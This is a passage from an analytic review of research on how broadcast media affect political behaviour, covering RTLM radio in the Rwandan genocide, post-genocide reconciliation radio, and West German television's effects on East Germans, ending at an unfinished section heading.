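In the area as a whole, Russian television raised the vote for politicians opposed to the new Ukrainian government, because most people there had supported pro-Russian candidates in the past. To take an invented example, suppose a station raises support for its cause by 6 percentage points among sympathetic people and lowers it by 3 points among hostile people. Overall support would rise by 3.3 points in a region where 70% are sympathetic, but fall by 0.3 points where only 30% are. A researcher who saw only the second region might conclude that the station had no influence, although it had changed support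 in both groups. The effect of Nazi radio that Adena and colleagues measure is also an average across sympathetic and hostile people, so it depends on the audience in 1930s Germany as well as on the broadcasts.

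## Did RTLM persuade or coordinate the killers in Rwanda?

Like Nazi radio, RTLM could have increased violence by persuading listeners to see the victims, or right and wrong, differently. It could also have coordinated listeners without changing their views, by showing them what others or the authorities would do. Coordination can embolden people who already want to attack, as a call to boycott Jewish shops might have done in Germany. People who want no part in an attack may also join out of fear, because they have heard on the radio what happens to those who refuse.

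Anyone trying to stop such a campaign might undo persuasion with a trusted rebuttal, but a rebuttal would do much less against coordination. People can disbelieve everything they hear about the victims and still conclude that the killing is about to start and that staying out of it is dangerous.

Many commentators have credited RTLM with enormous power. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda, compared radio there to the voice of God, and others nicknamed the station "radio machete". Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of a 2007 article, lists many such descriptions but objects that almost nobody had tested them.

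### What listeners heard

Rwanda's Hutu majority had governed since independence in 1962. Before that, the Tutsi, about a tenth of the population, had been the ruling elite. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front, an army of Tutsi refugees, invaded from Uganda. RTLM went on the air in July 1993. A month later the government and the rebels signed a peace agreement, which the station routinely denounced. One of RTLM's founders, Ferdinand Nahimana, had run the agency that regulated the media. He wrote editorials for the station and gave its journalists scripts to read.

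Many people tuned in for the music, jokes and gossip. *Echoes of violence* (Li, 2004) draws on three months of fieldwork among listeners, several of whom remembered the presenter Noël Hitimana. He had spent years at the government station greeting farmers at dawn, calling out the names of distant districts and of people he had drunk with the night before. He continued these greetings at RTLM. Days before the genocide, he sent a mocking one to an opposition journalist, hinting at the man's death, and the journalist died within days.

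On April 6, 1994, someone shot down the plane carrying President Habyarimana. Hutu extremists seized the government, and the killing spread across the country. By late July, when the rebels had won, at least 500,000 Tutsi were dead.

In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) summarizes how the broadcasts changed, relying mostly on the records of the tribunal that tried the station's founders. Before April 6, presenters described Rwandan history as the oppression of Hutu by Tutsi and accused named civilians of helping the rebels. They called the rebels cockroaches and often used the word for all Tutsi. After that date, they called openly for extermination. They named people to kill, sometimes told listeners where to find them, and read out the license plates of people trying to escape. They also made clear that the new government would not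 punish Hutu who killed.

### How each mechanism would produce violence

These broadcasts could have worked in both ways. Reports of rebel atrocities, and claims that local Tutsi were part of a conspiracy, could persuade listeners that their neighbors were about to attack them. A promise that nobody would be held to account for killing or looting informed listeners about the consequences of taking part, not about right and wrong. The message that Yanagizawa-Drott sums up as "kill or be killed" did both, since it meant that the Tutsi would kill Hutu who did not strike first and that Hutu who refused to take part would count as accomplices of the enemy. Militias and soldiers carried out that threat on thousands of people.

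A broadcast can also coordinate people who feel safe attacking only if many others join them. Suppose 30 men in a village would join an attack, but only if each expects at least 20 others to come. If none of them knows about the rest, no one will attack. A broadcast that all 30 hear, and that each knows the others have heard, can bring them all out at once without changing anyone's opinion of the Tutsi. If only ten of them can receive it, it may not bring anyone out.

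Yanagizawa-Drott's 2009 draft models radio as a public but imprecise signal to the ethnic majority of what they stand to gain from violence. In the 2012 version, broadcasts can help people coordinate, in addition to any direct effect of their content. The published 2014 article uses "persuasion" more broadly, to include learning that the government will not punish killers. Under the definitions above, such learning counts as coordination, so the article's evidence of a "direct persuasion effect" does not show that anyone's convictions changed.

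Several patterns could help separate coordination from persuasion. Coordination should matter most for group attacks, and its effect should grow sharply once a large share of a village can listen. It can work within hours, so it should affect both when violence begins and how many people join. Persuasion needs no such threshold, may build up over months, and should change people's beliefs. But nobody surveyed Rwandans' beliefs while RTLM was broadcasting. Yanagizawa-Drott also doesn't measure earlier hostility toward the Tutsi, so he can't look for the kind of backfire that Adena and colleagues used in Germany to argue against pure coordination.

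### More prosecutions where the signal reached

The prosecutions in Yanagizawa-Drott's data come from the gacaca courts, which Rwanda set up in 2001 to try people accused of taking part in the genocide. About 77,000 people faced charges as planners, leaders or members of organized groups, which at village level usually meant the militias, and about 432,000 for individual violence outside these groups.

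Few of the 1,065 villages in the study received RTLM well. Danning notes that in the median village, the signal reached only a tenth of the area. Just over a fifth of villages had no reception, and only 104 had reception across at least half their area.

Where coverage was one standard deviation higher (about 23 percentage points), the courts prosecuted 12–13% more people. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that a village with full coverage had 62–69% more people prosecuted than one with none. The increase per standard deviation was 13–14% for militia violence, which is statistically firm, and 10–11% for individual violence, which is significant only at the 10% level.

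Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of participation. If RTLM led to more deaths, fewer witnesses survived to accuse anyone, and the comparison understates the station's effect. Villages might also have differed in how readily people brought cases. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore used a household survey from 1999 and 2000, in which about 2,400 households in 332 villages reported births and deaths. Mothers in villages with better RTLM coverage had lost more of their children. The pattern appeared only in households that had lived in the same village during the genocide, and mainly among sons, whom the killers targeted more often. The survey does not record causes of death, but it is unlikely that biased prosecutions and unrelated deaths both followed RTLM's signal by chance.

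The placebo test does not cleanly isolate the effect of RTLM's content. Coverage by the government station, Radio Rwanda, had no significant effect on prosecutions, and Yanagizawa-Drott takes this as evidence that RTLM's content mattered, rather than access to radio. Richards, Baele and Coan (2019), in *Studying "Radio Machete"*, point out that the two stations shared staff, equipment and sometimes frequencies, and that by the start of the genocide Radio Rwanda was airing similarly extreme material. The authorities used both to give orders. If similar orders on Radio Rwanda had no effect, something besides the orders must explain RTLM's effect. One possible explanation is that listeners distrusted Radio Rwanda. Another is that internal power struggles largely paralyzed it in the opening weeks. On the morning after the president's death, for example, it played classical music while RTLM reported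 the news.

To estimate RTLM's total effect, Yanagizawa-Drott calculated how many people the courts would have prosecuted if the station had reached nobody.

| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM | Through coverage of the village itself | Through coverage of nearby villages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militia | 77,000 | 22,000 (29%) | 6,000 | 16,000 |
| Individual | 432,000 | 28,000 (6.5%) | 28,000 | No effect found |
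| Total | About 510,000 | 51,000 (10%) | 34,000 | 16,000 |

The figures are rounded, so they do not add up exactly. More than half of the 51,000 comes from individual violence, where the evidence is weaker.

RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths if deaths were proportional to prosecutions, an assumption Yanagizawa-Drott calls speculative. The number could be well above 50,000, because militias and other armed groups probably did most of the killing, and RTLM's estimated share of militia participation is almost three times its share of total participation.

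### Violence in the next village

Militia violence in a village depended on RTLM reception in other villages within 10 kilometers, as well as on reception in the village itself. Where the share of nearby people with reception was one standard deviation (18 percentage points) higher, participation in militia violence was 47.6% higher. Reception in villages between 10 and 20 kilometers away made no detectable difference.

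The spillovers were larger than the direct effect because far more people lived near a village than in it. In Yanagizawa-Drott's estimates, the coefficient on nearby coverage is about four times the coefficient on a village's own coverage. But about 96,600 people lived within ten kilometers of the average village, roughly 20 times the 4,850 who lived in the village itself. Each additional person nearby who could hear RTLM therefore had about a fifth of the effect of one in the village.

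Errors in the software's reception predictions could create false spillovers. Villages near others with good reception are more likely to have reception themselves, so if the software wrongly predicts no signal in one, the analysis may attribute the effect of its own reception to its neighbors' reception. Yanagizawa-Drott calculates that errors of a plausible size would produce a coefficient of 0.16. The actual estimate is 2.04, with a 95% confidence interval that starts at 0.53. The spillovers are probably real, but they could be only a quarter as large as the central estimate.

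Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that the broadcasts persuaded a few important people, who then recruited others face to face. Interviews with perpetrators support the claim about face-to-face recruitment. Local elites and violent young men typically formed a core group, then went to houses, markets and bars to gather men for manhunts and roadblocks. One killer told the journalist Jean Hatzfeld that the toughest pressure came from outside reinforcements and their enthusiasm.

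Whether RTLM persuaded the leaders is much less certain. The data are counts of prosecutions by village and don't include what leaders believed or listened to. Hard-liners may have needed only a signal to act. Some of the spillover may not reflect recruiting, since gacaca courts had jurisdiction over crimes committed in their area, wherever the accused lived. Danning points out that militia members who heard RTLM name a victim might have gone to a neighboring village to find that person, and the court there would then have prosecuted them. People who never heard RTLM and joined because armed men came to their door were not persuaded by its broadcasts.

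The way violence changed with radio coverage within a village also suggests coordination. Militia violence did not rise with coverage at low levels, but it rose sharply once the signal reached a large part of the village, as it would if men waited until they expected enough others to join. Individual violence showed no such threshold. Only about a tenth of villages had coverage of half their area or more, so the estimates for high coverage are imprecise. Persuasion could also produce a threshold if neighbors who had heard the same broadcast convinced each other it was true.

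Two other results point in different directions. RTLM had less effect on individual violence where Tutsi made up more of the population, perhaps because attacking them seemed riskier, which would mean people were weighing danger rather than changing their beliefs. But the station had about half as much effect where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher. Yanagizawa-Drott thinks this is because people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers. This result fits persuasion better, because other information should protect people more against false claims about their neighbors than against a credible threat from a militia.

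### What the killers said

In 2002, Straus surveyed 210 randomly chosen convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons, all of whom had confessed. About 85% of the 176 who answered a question about radio's influence said it had not led them to take part in attacks. When he asked for their most important reason for taking part, nobody named radio broadcasts. They cited intimidation by other Hutu, obedience, fear, revenge, anger and looting, and most said they had joined after someone approached them in person. Karnell's doctoral dissertation (2003) likewise found that direct contact with local authorities was the immediate trigger of violence among ordinary Hutu, while RTLM reinforced the authorities' efforts.

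The survey conflicts with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate less than it seems to. About 15% of respondents said that radio had led them to take part, while he attributes 10% of participation to RTLM. The two percentages measure different things, but each is plausible given the other. A man recruited at a market by a militia leader who had spent the morning listening to RTLM could also truthfully say that radio had not led him to take part.

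Perpetrators may misreport their motives. Blaming the radio would have been an easy way to shift responsibility, and so few did that their answers are more credible. But admitting to hatred is harder than claiming to have acted under threat, which could make coordination look more important than it was. People are also poor judges of what influenced them, especially eight years later.

The minority who blamed the radio were more likely to have led attacks and to have committed more violence. Straus cautions that the most violent men may have listened to RTLM because of its views. Those who said that radio had not influenced them often described the broadcasts as meant for the authorities. Those who said it had influenced them recalled learning what the authorities intended, which is coordination, and hearing Tutsi described as the enemy, which is closer to persuasion.

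Li's interviews show everyday coordination. One survivor said that local Hutu sometimes gathered outdoors in groups of up to 100 to listen to RTLM and plan the next day's killing. RTLM called the killing "work", a word that recalled the communal labor the state had long required of every household. Some people who did not want to kill used their knowledge of the schedules to hide or pretend to be ill when their turn came. But Li also heard of an opposition activist who became a militia leader after listening to RTLM's appeals to forget party differences and think only of ethnicity. His neighbors could not know whether he had changed his mind or joined the winning side.

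Straus also argues that RTLM could not have caused most of the violence because its range was too small and its worst broadcasts came too late. On range, he relied on a tribunal witness who said the Mount Muhe transmitter was weaker than the one in Kigali, when it was actually ten times as powerful. RTLM therefore probably reached further than Straus thought, though still only about a fifth of the population. A station with that reach could not have directly caused a nationwide genocide, but it could have caused a tenth of the participation.

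Straus notes that most of the killing was over by early May, while the most inflammatory broadcasts on record date from mid-May onward. But only four of the 34 transcripts he analyzed are dated to the first month of the genocide, and 11 have no date. Richards and colleagues have since located 251 RTLM transcripts in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, and could find no translation online for 147 of them. The transcripts from April are too few to show that the broadcasts were mild at the time. The timing argument also leaves out the nine months before the genocide, when RTLM was already teaching its audience to see Tutsi as enemies. A comparison between villages includes the effects of those earlier broadcasts but can't separate them from the effects of the orders that followed.

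Straus thinks radio coordinated elites, spurred some of the most violent people to act, and helped hard-liners defeat moderates. If RTLM helped hard-liners take control of the country, it may have increased violence even where nobody could hear it. Yanagizawa-Drott's figure of 51,000 leaves out any such nationwide effect. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* adds that Straus's main claim is that the broadcasts mattered only in a wider context of violence, and that an estimate of their average effect cannot disprove this claim.

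### Who was listening

Danning accepts that RTLM probably had some effect but doubts that coverage is a good measure of who heard it. There is little research on how Rwandans listened to the radio before the genocide, so he draws on studies of Zambia and Kenya, where men carried portable radios to the fields and people listened together in bars, shops and markets. Most Rwandan farmland is on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. A village with 5% coverage and another with 13% might have heard almost the same amount of RTLM if everyone spent the day on high ground. Li was told of a militia member who listened on the roof of his shop each morning, then climbed down and told people what he had heard.

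These are good reasons to doubt the estimate's precision, but most imply that it is too low. Random error in measuring exposure usually pulls an estimate toward zero. If people in villages without a signal heard RTLM elsewhere, the comparison counts them as unexposed, and any violence the station caused among them reduces the measured difference. Only an error connected with violence could exaggerate the effect. Danning suggests that a government resettlement program might have caused errors related to terrain, because the slopes that affect reception could also have affected whether families settled on hillsides or in valley bottoms. He does not show that these errors made coverage look more harmful than it was.

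He also tested whether knowing a village's RTLM coverage helps predict its violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three-quarters of the villages, predicted the number of prosecutions in the remaining quarter, and repeated the exercise with 100 random divisions of the data. The model would correctly pick the more violent of two villages 64.4% of the time with RTLM coverage included and 64.5% of the time without it. The results for militia and individual violence were almost as close, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

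Danning infers that coverage either fails to measure listening or had no effect on violence. But a real cause can add almost nothing to a prediction if it varies little or if other causes are much larger. Differences between communes account for 72% of the variation in coverage. The typical remaining difference, within communes, is about 12 percentage points, which would change the number of prosecutions by about 6% if Yanagizawa-Drott is right. That is rarely enough to determine which of two villages was more violent. The test shows that a map of RTLM's signal would have been nearly useless for predicting where the violence would be worst. It also shows that the estimate of 51,000 is based on small differences in coverage.

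### When the killing began

*Subnational Determinants of Killing in Rwanda* (Nyseth Brehm 2017) compares the number of deaths in 142 communes. More people died in communes near the center of the country, in those where the state's representatives met strong opposition, and in those where marriage and formal employment were less common. Danning reports that Nyseth Brehm found no significant association between deaths and RTLM coverage, even after accounting for radio ownership.

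Averaging across a commune removes the differences in reception that hills create between neighboring villages, which make the natural experiment convincing, and leaves broader differences between regions. RTLM's coverage was better in the north, where fewer Tutsi lived and from which the rebels advanced to stop the killing, so a comparison between regions could hide a harmful effect. Still, commune averages should largely capture spillovers within ten kilometers, which account for most of the estimated effect on the militias. Nyseth Brehm's result is therefore a reason to doubt that these spillovers were as large as Yanagizawa-Drott's central estimate.

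She returned to the question with two colleagues, under her later surname, in *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton 2024). They used new data on RTLM's coverage and what they describe as more accurate measures of participation. They again found no significant association between coverage and the number of people who took part, but violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas with coverage. Straus had found no clear link between the station's range and the timing of violence, but he had to guess at the range and compare four hypothetical maps.

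Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues suggest that information from the radio helped create a critical mass of people who started the killing locally. This is what we would expect from coordination, with men who were already willing to kill learning that it was time to start, and most of those who joined later doing so because of people they met. An earlier start could also have led to more deaths without increasing the number of perpetrators, because the killers had more time before the rebels arrived.

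The evidence for coordination is therefore stronger than the evidence for persuasion. Perpetrators described coordination, and both the threshold in militia violence and the early onset are consistent with it. Nothing rules out persuasion, particularly in the months before April, but nobody has isolated its effect. Yanagizawa-Drott's 10% is a reasonable central estimate from the best natural experiment available, though the true figure could be much smaller given the newer null result on participation. Even at 10%, about nine in ten of those prosecuted would have taken part without RTLM.

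### Norms and beliefs after the genocide

Later research in Rwanda measured attitudes directly. In a year-long field experiment published in 2009, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck had some communities listen to a radio soap opera about two communities in conflict, which carried messages about reducing prejudice and violence. Other communities heard a soap opera about health. The reconciliation drama changed listeners' perceptions of social norms (what people around them do and approve of) but did little to change their personal beliefs. It also changed some of their behavior, including their willingness to disagree openly and to cooperate.

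This resembles coordination in peacetime, in which a message shows people what their neighbors will accept. It also suggests that radio can change how people treat each other without first changing their private beliefs. But listeners to Paluck's drama faced no threats and heard it as part of an experiment, while RTLM's audience was listening to a government at war.

Blouin and Mukand (2019) studied a much longer campaign, in which the new Rwandan government used state radio after 1994 to promote a shared national identity in place of ethnic ones. Like Yanagizawa-Drott, they estimated the effect of the broadcasts by using differences in reception where hills block the signal. Rwanda's government is repressive and closely manages what people say about reconciliation, so survey answers might only repeat the official line. The researchers therefore ran experiments designed to reveal ethnic attitudes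 through behavior. People with more exposure to state radio placed less weight on ethnicity, trusted members of the other group more, and were more willing to meet them face to face.

Blouin and Mukand conclude that the change was more than superficial, though people who have learned to hide their views may also do so in an experiment. If they are right, radio changed how Rwandans thought about one another, which goes further than the shift in norms that Paluck found. Paluck's listeners heard one drama for a year, while Blouin and Mukand's had been exposed for much longer to a government station that kept repeating the same message.

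## West German television in East Germany and its unintended effects

Many Rwandans tuned in to RTLM for its music and jokes, and heard its politics because they were already listening. A source's influence may depend more on what its audience uses it for than on its message. If people watch a foreign channel for its films, its news may have little effect on them, while the films may have unintended political effects.

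West German television is a good test because its message was so unwelcome to the East German state. ARD and ZDF carried serious news and two political magazines, *Kontraste* and *Kennzeichen D*, that often reported on East Germany. Yet Kern and Hainmueller found that young East Germans who watched Western television because they could receive it were more supportive of the regime as a result. Most scholars had assumed that such broadcasts weakened the regime, and the political scientist George Quester called their availability a "constant threat of destabilization and ferment".

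About a tenth of East Germans had no Western signal. They lived around Dresden in the southeast and in a smaller area on the northeastern coast. East Germans joked that ARD stood for "Außer Rügen und Dresden" (except Rügen, an island in the northeast, and Dresden). People in these areas had little to watch but state television, which Bursztyn and Cantoni, in *A Tear in the Iron Curtain* (2016), describe as a drab mix of propaganda and Soviet films. By 1989, 98% of East German households owned a set, and people with and without Western channels watched for about the same amount of time. The main difference was that people with Western channels could choose something other than state television.

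### Regime support among viewers

The survey came from the Central Institute for Youth Research, a state body founded to advise the authorities on young people. Party officials approved its questionnaires, and the government kept most of its results secret. Between November 1988 and February 1989, the institute questioned 3,564 students, apprentices and young workers in eight districts. Their average age was 23. Most respondents in the Dresden district never watched Western television, while almost all those in the other seven watched it.

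Respondents rated their agreement with three statements about the regime on a scale from 1 (fully disagree) to 4 (fully agree).

| Statement | Largely or fully agreed | Viewers minus non-viewers | Estimated effect of watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview | 64% | −0.08 | +0.20 |
| I feel closely attached to East Germany | 78% | −0.01 | +0.26 |
| Political power is exercised in ways consistent with my views | 66% | −0.01 | +0.19 |

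Comparing viewers with non-viewers reveals almost nothing about the effect of Western television, because people partly chose whether to watch. About a third of the Dresden respondents watched it at least occasionally. Some lived on hills that a weak signal reached, and others must have gone to some trouble to receive it. These viewers were probably less fond of the regime than their neighbors, so the Dresdeners who never watched were unusually loyal. In the other districts, most of the few who never watched could easily have done so but chose not to, and many of them were probably loyal too.

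An invented example with similar proportions shows how this can hide an effect. Suppose a third of Dresdeners watch and average 2.4 on the scale, while the rest never watch and average 2.7, so the district averages 2.6. Suppose everyone elsewhere watches and averages 2.7. Across the country, viewers and non-viewers have almost the same average, so television appears to have no effect. But support is 0.1 points higher where the signal arrives. Since the signal adds two-thirds of the population to the audience, the exposure effect is 0.1 divided by two-thirds, or 0.15 points.

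Kern and Hainmueller make the same calculation, adjusting for age, sex, parents' occupations and other characteristics, and get estimates from 0.19 to 0.26. An effect of 0.2 is equivalent to one viewer in five moving up one step, for example from "largely disagree" to "largely agree". The paper describes the change as an increase of 11–15%, but on a scale from 1 to 4 it is about 7–9% of the average answer. The coverage effect is smaller, at roughly 0.12 to 0.16, because the signal did not change everyone's viewing.

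The direction of the effect is better established than its size. For two of the three statements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to more than 0.3. With a more flexible method and the full set of controls, both estimates are just short of significant at the 5% level.

### Escapism and deterrence

German researchers had already suggested two ways Western television might help the regime. According to the escapism hypothesis, watching it made a dull life more bearable. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas and clubs, and the historian Stefan Wolle wrote that the country "collectively emigrated" to the West each night in front of the television. According to the deterrence hypothesis, Western programs made socialism look better by showing unemployment, crime and drug abuse in the West.

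To test escapism, Kern and Hainmueller use the answers of about 1,150 of the respondents, whom the institute asked how satisfied they were with the available leisure activities. Watching Western television raised satisfaction by 0.40 on a five-point scale, a clearly significant effect. They test deterrence with a question about how attached people felt to West Germany. Watching lowered attachment by about 0.17, but the confidence interval runs from roughly −0.39 to +0.05, so it may have had no effect.

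They conclude that escapism was the main reason regime support increased. The evidence favors this explanation, but less decisively than it appears from the two numbers. People can feel attached to West Germany because of its language, their relatives or its football and still fear its unemployment. A question about unemployment or crime would have tested deterrence much better, but the institute was not free to ask one. The larger effect on leisure also doesn't show that satisfied viewers became more supportive of the regime, though this is plausible and fits other evidence about viewing habits. When East Germans told the state broadcaster what they wanted changed, they asked for more entertainment and less politics.

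Resentment could also explain the results. Dresdeners knew that nearly everyone else in the country could watch Western television, and they complained to the authorities that they could not. Being left out might have made them less satisfied with their leisure and with the regime, even if Western television did little to please those who had it. Escapism and resentment both predict the same gap between districts, but they differ on what would have happened if nobody in East Germany had received Western television. The whole population would have been as discontented as Dresden if escapism is the right explanation, whereas much of Dresden's discontent would have disappeared if resentment is, because other East Germans would not have had Western television either.

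### Hidden opinions, exit visas and satellite dishes

People living under a dictatorship may give a pollster the safe answer. The institute tried to reduce their fear by handing out unmarked questionnaires to whole groups, such as a lecture class, and collecting them in a sealed urn. About a third of respondents were willing to disagree that political power was exercised in line with their views.

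Some respondents certainly still hid their opinions, but this would bias the result only if people with Western television did so more often. Kern and Hainmueller think such a difference very unlikely. They compared Dresden with each of the other seven districts and found similar effects, which is some evidence that the climate of fear in any one of those seven does not explain the result. The comparisons would not reveal something peculiar to Dresden, because all of them include it.

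A 1984 survey helps with that problem because it included 167 people in Greifswald, a northeastern town where most residents also had no Western signal. When Kern and Hainmueller replaced Dresden with Greifswald, they again found that watching West German television raised support for the regime. The Greifswald sample is small and comes from one town, but this is their only survey comparison that leaves Dresden out.

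Applications to emigrate are harder to fake than survey answers, because applicants risked losing their jobs or being prosecuted. In 1988, the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, more than twice the average of the eight districts. East Berlin came second with 11.8, even though its residents could easily watch Western television, so reception was not the only influence.

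The pattern also appears inside the Dresden district, where some counties could receive West German television. From 1985 to 1988, counties without access averaged 6.0 applications per 1,000 residents, and those with full or partial access averaged 2.8. The rate was highest without access and lowest with full access in each of the four years. But this comparison covers only 16 counties and has no statistical controls. A rural county near a transmitter may differ from a city in a valley in many ways besides reception.

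The regime also came to tolerate Western television. In 1961 party youth squads tore down hundreds of antennas that pointed west. By the 1980s, 85–90% of East Germans watched Western television regularly, and state housing companies sometimes paid for shared antennas that carried it. In the town of Weissenberg, residents installed an illegal satellite dish. Local party officials asked the authorities to let it stay, reporting that people were "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave the country. In August 1988 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, removed almost all restrictions on private dishes.

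Kern and Hainmueller take the archives as evidence that the leadership had come to see Western television as stabilizing. But the Weissenberg officials had a strong reason to exaggerate, since they wanted to avoid a fight with the whole town. A government may also permit something because banning it would cause trouble, without believing that it does any good. The files show most clearly that taking Western television away would have created problems for the government.

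### Protest in 1989

Less than a year after the survey, mass protests helped bring down the regime. Western television might have contributed by helping people coordinate. State media at first ignored the demonstrations, while the West German channels ARD and ZDF showed them. Viewers who saw thousands of people march and return home safely learned that others were willing to act, and could join them without changing their opinion of the regime.

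Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern (2015), in *A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television*, tested whether access to Western television affected protest, using records of 2,734 protests between September 1989 and March 1990. The records came mainly from the police and the security ministry, which avoids relying on Western reporters to count protests. They used hazard models, which estimate how likely an event is in each place at each time, given that place's characteristics. After controlling for more than 20 differences between counties, they found that protests were neither more nor less likely where people could receive Western television.

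Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015) describes further checks. The result was the same before and after the Berlin Wall fell, for the first protest in each county, and when the models accounted for protest spreading from one county to the next. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) reports that an earlier article by Kern alone also concluded that it did not.

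This is good evidence that each county's protests did not depend on its own reception, but weaker evidence about the revolution as a whole. If someone in a covered county saw a march on the news and telephoned a cousin in Dresden, the broadcast influenced both counties, and the study would miss this nationwide effect. Two opposite effects could also cancel out, if the entertainment made people more content while they learned from the news when to protest.

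Western radio is a similar case. Observers on both sides credited RIAS, the American-run station in West Berlin, with spreading the East German uprising of June 1953. *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, by Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff, used differences in signal strength between municipalities to test this and found no evidence for it. The results suggest that the uprising probably spread through personal ties.

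Personal contact also seems to have mattered later. In 1972 East Germany agreed to make visits from West Germans easier, but the restrictions differed between districts. Stegmann (2018) compared places on either side of the boundaries between stricter and looser districts. Places where travel was easier had more Western visitors, more protest during the transition to democracy, and less support for the party that succeeded the communists. Visitors may have been more persuasive than television because their hosts could question them. Unlike television, they also did not provide evening entertainment that made staying at home more pleasant.

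### What former viewers bought

By 1990 people everywhere in East Germany could receive Western television and buy Western goods. Differences that remained between the two groups of regions after that would be lasting effects of what people had watched earlier.

Bursztyn and Cantoni looked for such effects in household spending. East German television had no advertising until shortly before reunification, while ARD showed less than 20 minutes a day. Companies normally aim advertisements at likely customers, so it is hard to tell whether the advertisements caused the purchases. The effect of advertising is unusually easy to isolate here because companies were not aiming at East Germans, who could not buy the products.

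A survey of 9,305 East German households in 1993 showed no difference in income, total spending, saving or borrowing between regions that had been covered by West German television and those that had not. The estimates largely rule out an increase in total spending of more than about 2%. But for each extra minute a day that ARD had spent advertising a type of product in the 1980s, households in the covered regions spent 1.5% more on it. Soap, toothpaste and other body care products took up 18% of advertising time, and spending on them was about 4.4% higher.

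By 1998 the figure had fallen from 1.5% to 0.2%, which is not distinguishable from zero. By then, former non-viewers had seen the same advertisements for eight years. Decades of one-sided exposure had produced a modest difference, which disappeared once everyone had the same sources.

### Effort, luck and ambition

Television's effects on beliefs may last longer than its effects on shopping habits. Hennighausen (2012), in *Exposure to Television and Individual Beliefs*, combined an East German survey from the late 1980s with a panel that interviewed the same people repeatedly during the 1990s. People from regions with Western television were more inclined to think that success comes from effort rather than luck. The difference appeared before reunification and seems to have lasted up to ten years after it.

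Hyll and Schneider (2013), in *The Causal Effect of Watching TV on Material Aspirations*, found that watching West German television also made East Germans want more material goods. This fits poorly with a simple account of escapism, because people who want things that a planned economy does not supply should be less content with it. Viewers could still have become more content if the pleasure of watching outweighed the frustration. They might also have absorbed an individualist belief about effort from Western programs and still agreed with statements about socialism. But nobody predicted this combination before seeing the results.

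### Attitudes toward foreigners

Few foreigners lived in East Germany, and the state kept most of them apart from the population. *Economic Effects of Television Exposure, Social Media and Habit Formation* (Hartmann, 2022) includes a study, written with Lars Hornuf and Marc Oliver Rieger, of whether seeing foreigners on Western television had made East German viewers less hostile to them. The researchers examined one week of programs from each of 1980, 1985 and 1988. Foreign content made up 26% of Western programs and 14% of Eastern ones in 1980, and 32% and 18% in 1985. In 1988 both shares were about 20%, though much of the foreign content on Eastern television came from other communist countries.

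The first analysis used a 1990 survey of 1,624 people aged 12 to 26 in the districts of Dresden, Leipzig and Chemnitz. Those in Leipzig and Chemnitz, which had Western television, were more willing to have a drink with a foreigner, invite one home or marry one. The differences were small, at 0.12 to 0.16 standard deviations of underlying willingness. The groups did not differ in national pride or in their wish for a strong leader, so the result does not simply reflect stronger nationalism in Dresden. But the survey covered only three districts, and only Dresden lacked Western television, so anything else that made young people there warier of foreigners would look like an effect of television.

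The second part of the study examines older East Germans' attitudes during the refugee debates of 2016 and 2018. Those who remembered more frequent viewing of *Tagesschau*, ARD's main news program, were slightly more positive about refugees. A one-standard-deviation increase in past viewing was associated with 0.12 points more agreement, on an 11-point scale, that refugees were good for the economy, and with a 1.5-percentage-point higher chance of having donated to refugees.

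This does not show that the effect lasted for three decades, because the analysis compares people by how much they say they watched instead of using the natural experiment. Those who sought out Western news in the 1980s may always have been more curious about the world. Former viewers were not more tolerant of same-sex marriage or transgender people, which is evidence against a general difference in tolerance, but interest in foreign countries could lead someone both to watch the news and to sympathize with refugees. The study's last measures are again compared by regional coverage. Areas where Western television had been available had fewer votes for far-right parties from 1990 to 2017, and fewer arson attacks on refugee housing and incidents at anti-refugee demonstrations from 2015 to 2018.

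### Murder and arson after reunification

In *Western TV and Crimes against Foreigners in East Germany*, Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka (2026) report a much larger effect in the violent years just after reunification. They used newspaper reports of 236 cases of arson and murder, including attempts, against foreigners between January 1991 and June 1993. Counties that had received Western television had 1.9 fewer such crimes per 100,000 residents than comparable counties that had not, a difference larger than the average rate of 1.7 across all counties.

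The estimated effect can be larger than the average crime rate because 190 of the 215 counties had reception, and their low rates dominate the average. The 25 counties without reception had 3.1 crimes per 100,000 residents, so the estimate implies that Western television prevented about three in five of the attacks that would otherwise have occurred. An effect this large could still be consistent with the small differences in attitudes in 1990, because a small shift in average opinion can greatly change the number of people with extreme views. If hostility followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.15 standard deviations would nearly halve the number of people beyond a point that only one in 10,000 reaches.

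The evidence for an effect of this size is weak, however. In a county of 50,000 people, the estimated difference is about one attack every two and a half years, and almost half of all counties had no attacks. The confidence interval runs from 3.7 fewer crimes to 0.1 fewer, so the true effect could be trivial.

The two groups of counties also differed in ways that could affect violence. Those without reception averaged 162 kilometers by road from the western border, compared with 68 for the rest. The counties without reception also had higher unemployment, and the Nazis had won 37% of the vote there in 1932, compared with 33% in the others. Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka control for distance and unemployment in their main estimate. Adding controls for the Nazi vote, the economic shock of the 1990 currency union and a measure of press coverage reduces the effect to 1.7, significant only at the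 10% level.

Counties with a signal strength close to the cutoff should be the most alike. Among the 51 nearest to it, the effect falls to 1.2, with a standard error of 1.1, and is no longer distinguishable from zero. The authors argue that the sample is small and that many of these counties had only partial reception, which would shrink a real effect. Both points are fair, but the estimate would also shrink if it had partly reflected differences between remote and central regions.

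### Less schooling

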